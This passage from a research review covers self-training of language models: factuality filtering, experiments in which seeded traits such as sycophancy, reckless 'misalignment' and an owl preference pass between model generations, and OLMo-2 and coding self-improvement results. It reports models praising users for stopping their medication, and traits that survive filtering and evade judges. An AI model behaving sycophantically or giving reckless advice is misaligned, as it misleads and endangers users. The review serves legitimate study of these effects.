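| Human, Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed the most errors, largely because the model refused to write about half of the people. Its FActScore was 76.4, compared with 34.1 for unfiltered human answers, but this is misleading because FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported. The refusals were mostly appropriate, since almost all of them concerned people about whom the ordinary model made things up. But on a test that mixes real questions with ones about invented concepts, 29% of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were to questions with real answers, compared with 21% for the ordinary model.

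The likely-claims filter removed about a third of the errors and almost no correct information, so it is the better choice for a developer who can't accept many refusals. The comparison doesn't show which kind of check is better in general, because Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite start from different texts and use different rewriting models.

Removing only some of the unknown claims from training answers may do little to reduce factual errors. Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals fixed. Sources supported 51.8% of the trained model's claims when all the claims in its training answers were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. The answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

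## Experiments in which traits did not amplify

Judges, filters, hidden reference texts and sampling settings drove most of the changes described so far. Without them, a model's odd trait tends to stay the same or fade in new models trained on its answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Zephaniah Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago deliberately gave models such traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

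### Seven seeded traits

| Trait | How a model with the trait answers |
|---|---|
| Bliss | In a mystical, gushing tone |
| Lucky | With superstitious optimism |
| Hopelessness | By doubting that its own advice is any use |
| Sycophancy | By praising any plan, such as replacing all of one's books with rocks |
| Misanthropy | With cynicism about human nature |
| Misalignment | With reckless advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up |
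| NVIDIA bear | With pessimism about NVIDIA's shares |

The researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal problems. In each later round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous answers and had it write the next set, so only text passed between rounds.

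GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. Writing s(M) for a model's trait score, the change by round j is:

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)

A run counted as amplification if Δⱼ reached 15 points in any round from the fourth onwards. A steady rise of ten points therefore doesn't count, and a run whose seed model already scores 90 can't qualify. But a single round at or above the threshold is enough, even if the trait then fades.

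Roe and colleagues tried three kinds of training. They ran SFT on assistant models with 4 and 70 billion parameters, and DPO on the smaller of the two. The third kind, document training, was meant to imitate pretraining on web text. Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral openings, such as a news headline, and their successors trained on the resulting documents.

### Mostly persistence or decay

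Most traits stayed level or faded under SFT and document training. Of 270 document-training runs, 12 amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment.

The rare cases of amplification depended on small details. SFT made the lucky trait grow with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples the trait's score fell almost to zero by the sixth round. More data made the outcome steadier without strengthening the traits. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score hardly changed, and in some settings the trait persisted for at least 20 rounds.

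Chance probably explains part of this. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait. In a batch of 30 answers, the share showing it will typically differ from half by about 9 percentage points. If every student copied its batch exactly, these errors would add up to about 18 points over four rounds. With 1,000 answers per round, the total would be about 3 points. Students also copy imperfectly, and because each one starts without the trait and has to learn it from the answers, losses are more likely than gains.

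The researchers reran settings in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seed. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that started from the same seed model, but in only one of 170 when the seed model was retrained too. The second figure is low partly because retrained seed models often had little of the trait to pass on. Seeding was sensitive to small changes, and going from 14 to 16 seed examples could raise a model's hopelessness score from 5 points to 40.

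In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a trait can fade. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, then repeated the process with each new copy's outputs until they had ten copies. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The first copy did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, so each copy after the first kept, on average, about 90% of the previous copy's rate. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

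The researchers picked two of their three starting models because many of those models' outputs passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical. They also found that a trait can be present without appearing in the output. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-trained models.

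### The exception: DPO that builds on itself

Repeated DPO amplified traits reliably. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and no judge checked for the trait. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Training continued from the latest model's parameters instead of a fresh copy, with that model as DPO's reference.

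The lucky and bliss traits grew in many different settings, and in some runs almost every answer became an extreme case. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment grew very little. The traits mostly stayed level when each round instead restarted from the initial model and used the same kind of answer pairs.

A small calculation shows why carrying the parameters over matters so much. Let d be the difference between the latest model and the initial one in the log-odds of showing the trait. DPO pushes the model further along that difference, so suppose that one round adds k times d:

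continuing: d' = d + kd = (1 + k)d

restarting: d' = kd

If training continues, any positive k makes the difference grow. If training restarts, the difference grows only when k is above 1, that is, when a single round adds more than the whole difference it learns from. The table uses k = 0.5, with an initial model that shows the trait in 10% of answers and a first successor that shows it in 12%:

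| Further rounds of DPO | Continuing | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 10% |
| 8 | 95% | 10% |

The real scores behaved similarly, staying close to the initial model in early rounds and climbing more steeply later. One restarted setting, which used a constant learning rate and many pairs per round, did show growth. That fits a larger k, but the growth stopped after the second round, which the calculation doesn't predict.

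Carrying the parameters over from one round to the next is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they did this in document training. Under SFT, hopelessness grew in some settings and collapsed in others, whether they carried the parameters over or restarted. Liu and Han found something similar in plain self-training of StableLM-2-1.6B. After three rounds, continuing and restarting gave about the same variety and perplexity. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, growth was rare and fragile under SFT and document training. It was reliable only under DPO that carried the parameters over, where the training signal also pushed the model away from an earlier one. That earlier model didn't have to be the initial one, since the lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back.

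The experiment builds in a more consistent preference than real users would show. Some users would dislike the newer answers, and their choices would partly offset those of users who prefer them. But growth would stop only if the offset were complete, because even a small k compounds in the calculation.

### Restarting as a remedy

A developer who updates a model repeatedly on preference data could restart from the initial model each time. However, the restarted model loses whatever the earlier updates taught it unless the earlier data is included again, and including it quickly increases the amount of training. If ten updates each add one batch of data, continuing from the latest model means training on 10 batches in total, while restarting each time with all the data collected so far means training on 55.

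Restarting from the base model each round need not reduce answer quality. *LLM2LLM* (2024), a method that enlarges a small training set over several rounds, found that restarting gave up to 9% better accuracy than continuing from the previous round's model, provided that each new run used the accumulated data. This is probably because a model trained repeatedly on the same few original examples fits them too closely. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that continued from a fine-tuned checkpoint performed 96% as well as one that started from the base model.

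Restarting from a fresh copy of the model removes only what has accumulated in the parameters. The owl preference persisted across ten fresh copies because the training data transmitted it, and the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models may have spread to later models through reused answers. A developer who restarts but keeps all the old answers in the training data could therefore bring the trait back.

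As a milder version, Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another before a restart. They also propose alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset. That would probably use fewer resources than a full restart, but they haven't tested it.

### Does a trait spoil the model before it gets far?

When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse. The lucky model trained with SFT on 40 answers per round eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the question. In document training, the misaligned model's sentences became short, repetitive insults. The researchers call this trade-off a natural shield because such a model is useless.

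This protection was weaker under DPO. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the lucky trait grew, and the model's text became less predictable at first, so the model hadn't just settled on one stock answer. However, sentences got much shorter, and the bliss model wrote strings of reassurances such as "You're not broken. You're not failing." These changes barely affected GPT-4o-mini's coherence score, but they showed up in a simple count of characters per sentence.

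A developer could still release a mildly changed model, since the worst damage came in runs where the trait had become extreme. A rise in sycophancy from 20 to 35 points would count as amplification, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would write badly. Users might even prefer it. Sycophancy also did the least visible damage under SFT, where models stayed fluent while they praised people for stopping their medication. OpenAI released models with a goblin habit because no evaluation had failed, and a model with a small rise in a likeable trait could be released for the same reason.

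### What the result says about length, phrases and errors

None of the seven traits is verbosity, stock phrasing or factual error, so the null result is only indirect evidence about them. It does suggest that training successors on a model's text is not enough by itself to amplify the model's habits. But a seeded trait is absent from the initial model, so each restart from that model tends to weaken it. A chat model is usually wordy from the start, and restarting would return it to the same wordiness.

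A 100-point score would also miss a rare word becoming more common, which is the kind of change that made the goblins noticeable. If a word goes from appearing in one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a judge reading answers to 12 questions will almost never see it. Stock phrasing did grow as a side effect in one case, where the amplified sycophantic models resorted to praise of the form "You're not just X, you're Y".

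Length can also drift without a judge. Liu and Han tested eight models with independent random seeds, and in five of them the text grew longer over three rounds while perplexity rose by at least a third and at most doubled. In Liu's GPT-2 experiment, also without a judge, connectives more than doubled. DPO on a model's own answers can more than double their length, which is consistent with the finding that DPO amplifies traits most reliably.

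### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training on a much larger scale. They used OLMo-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them, continuing from its current parameters. It wrote either with no prompt or by continuing openings of 3 or 64 tokens from the original data.

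The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, along with perplexity on the original data, where lower is better:

| After three rounds | 7B average | 7B perplexity | 13B average | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| No prompt | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3-token openings | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64-token openings | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

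The paper calls this model collapse, a strong term for a loss of one or two points, but the decline was steady and no condition led to improvement. Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, comes closest to measuring factual error. On it, the smaller model's score fell from 29.0 to between 26.0 and 27.8, and the larger model's fell from 34.5 to between 32.0 and 33.0.

Another experiment tested filtering by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. The 7B model wrote three billion tokens without a prompt and was then trained on one third of the texts. After one round, the average score was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable third, the same as without a filter. The first two filters may have prevented a small loss, but none of them improved the model. A model's own probabilities seem to be a poor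 guide to which of its texts it should be trained on.

To check whether further training was itself harmful, Nakamura and colleagues trained the original models on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings. The 13B model's average was then 65.1 or 65.3, depending on the source, compared with 64.5 after one round on its own text, so the self-generated text did cause some damage. GPT-4o also judged most of that text worse than the original data. With no prompt, it preferred the 7B model's text in 11% of comparisons in the first round and 1% by the third.

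They conclude that self-improvement depends on people adding outside intelligence through prompts, filters and other parts of the pipeline. That fits their results, but it's hard to reconcile with an experiment in which training on unchecked answers made models better at programming.

### Unfiltered answers that improved coding

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on one unchecked solution per programming problem, and all six improved, by between 2 and 13 percentage points. In the best result, the share of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's decoding temperature, without training, raised the share to only 43.5%.

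*Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes a sharpening mechanism, which helps when a model's most likely answers are also its best. In that case, the model has knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't fully use.

This is easy to see in code, which has two very different kinds of position. After `if n ==`, there is often only one sensible value to write, and Zhang and colleagues call this a lock. The start of a function can be a fork, where either a loop or a recursive call may work. Raising the temperature makes the model vary its approach at forks instead of repeating the same one, but it also causes more errors at locks.

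Training can treat the two differently. The 30B model wrote its training data at temperature 1.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.8. Suppose that at a lock the right token has a probability of 96% and four wrong ones have 1% each, while at a fork three good tokens have 45%, 35% and 18% and two bad ones have 1% each. The sampling settings turn these into the following training targets:

| Position | Original probabilities | Training target |
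|---|---|---|
| Lock, right token | 96% | 100% |
| Lock, wrong tokens | 4% in total | 0% |
| Fork, good tokens | 45%, 35%, 18% | 41%, 35%, 23% |
| Fork, bad tokens | 2% in total | 0% |

At the lock, the high temperature lowers the right token's probability to 81%, which is still above the threshold, so truncation removes every other token. At the fork, all three good tokens remain and their probabilities become more equal. Small changes at the locks add up over a whole program. In a program with 30 such locks, sampled without truncation, raising the probability of the right token from 96% to 99.5% at each lock raises the chance of getting them all right from 29% to 86%. After training, a developer can also raise the temperature to explore more approaches with less risk of mistakes.

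The results support this account. After training, the 30B model solved 71.6% of problems in at least one of five attempts, up from 53.5%. This gain was larger than the gain on the first attempt. If training had only made the model repeat its most common solution, extra attempts would have helped less.

General text probably has fewer locks than code, which could partly explain why OLMo-2 gained nothing. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. The coding result shows that a model can improve without a checker or a stronger teacher.

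Some of the smaller models got worse on tests outside competitive programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition because it often carried over its habit of answering with a block of code when the question called for a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell programming. The 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores on these tests.

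Repeating the process can also reduce variety. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran five rounds of unfiltered self-training on a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. With ordinary sampling, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but the average number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts at a problem fell from 12.8 to 8.5. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 72.0% to 70.4%.

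Higher-temperature, truncated sampling like that of Zhang and colleagues preserved more variety but lowered first-attempt accuracy by 1.85 points. One possible reason is that Long and colleagues tested every model at the same decoding settings, while Zhang and colleagues chose settings for each trained model.

The proposed remedy, SPECTRUM, changes the model only while it writes the training data. It weakens internal signals that have little effect on the probability the model assigns to 50 fixed reference solutions, then restores the original parameters before training. After five rounds, first-attempt accuracy was 40.3%, and the model still wrote 11.5 different correct programs per problem. These figures come from a single training run, but on this evidence a developer can keep most of the gain in accuracy without losing much variety.
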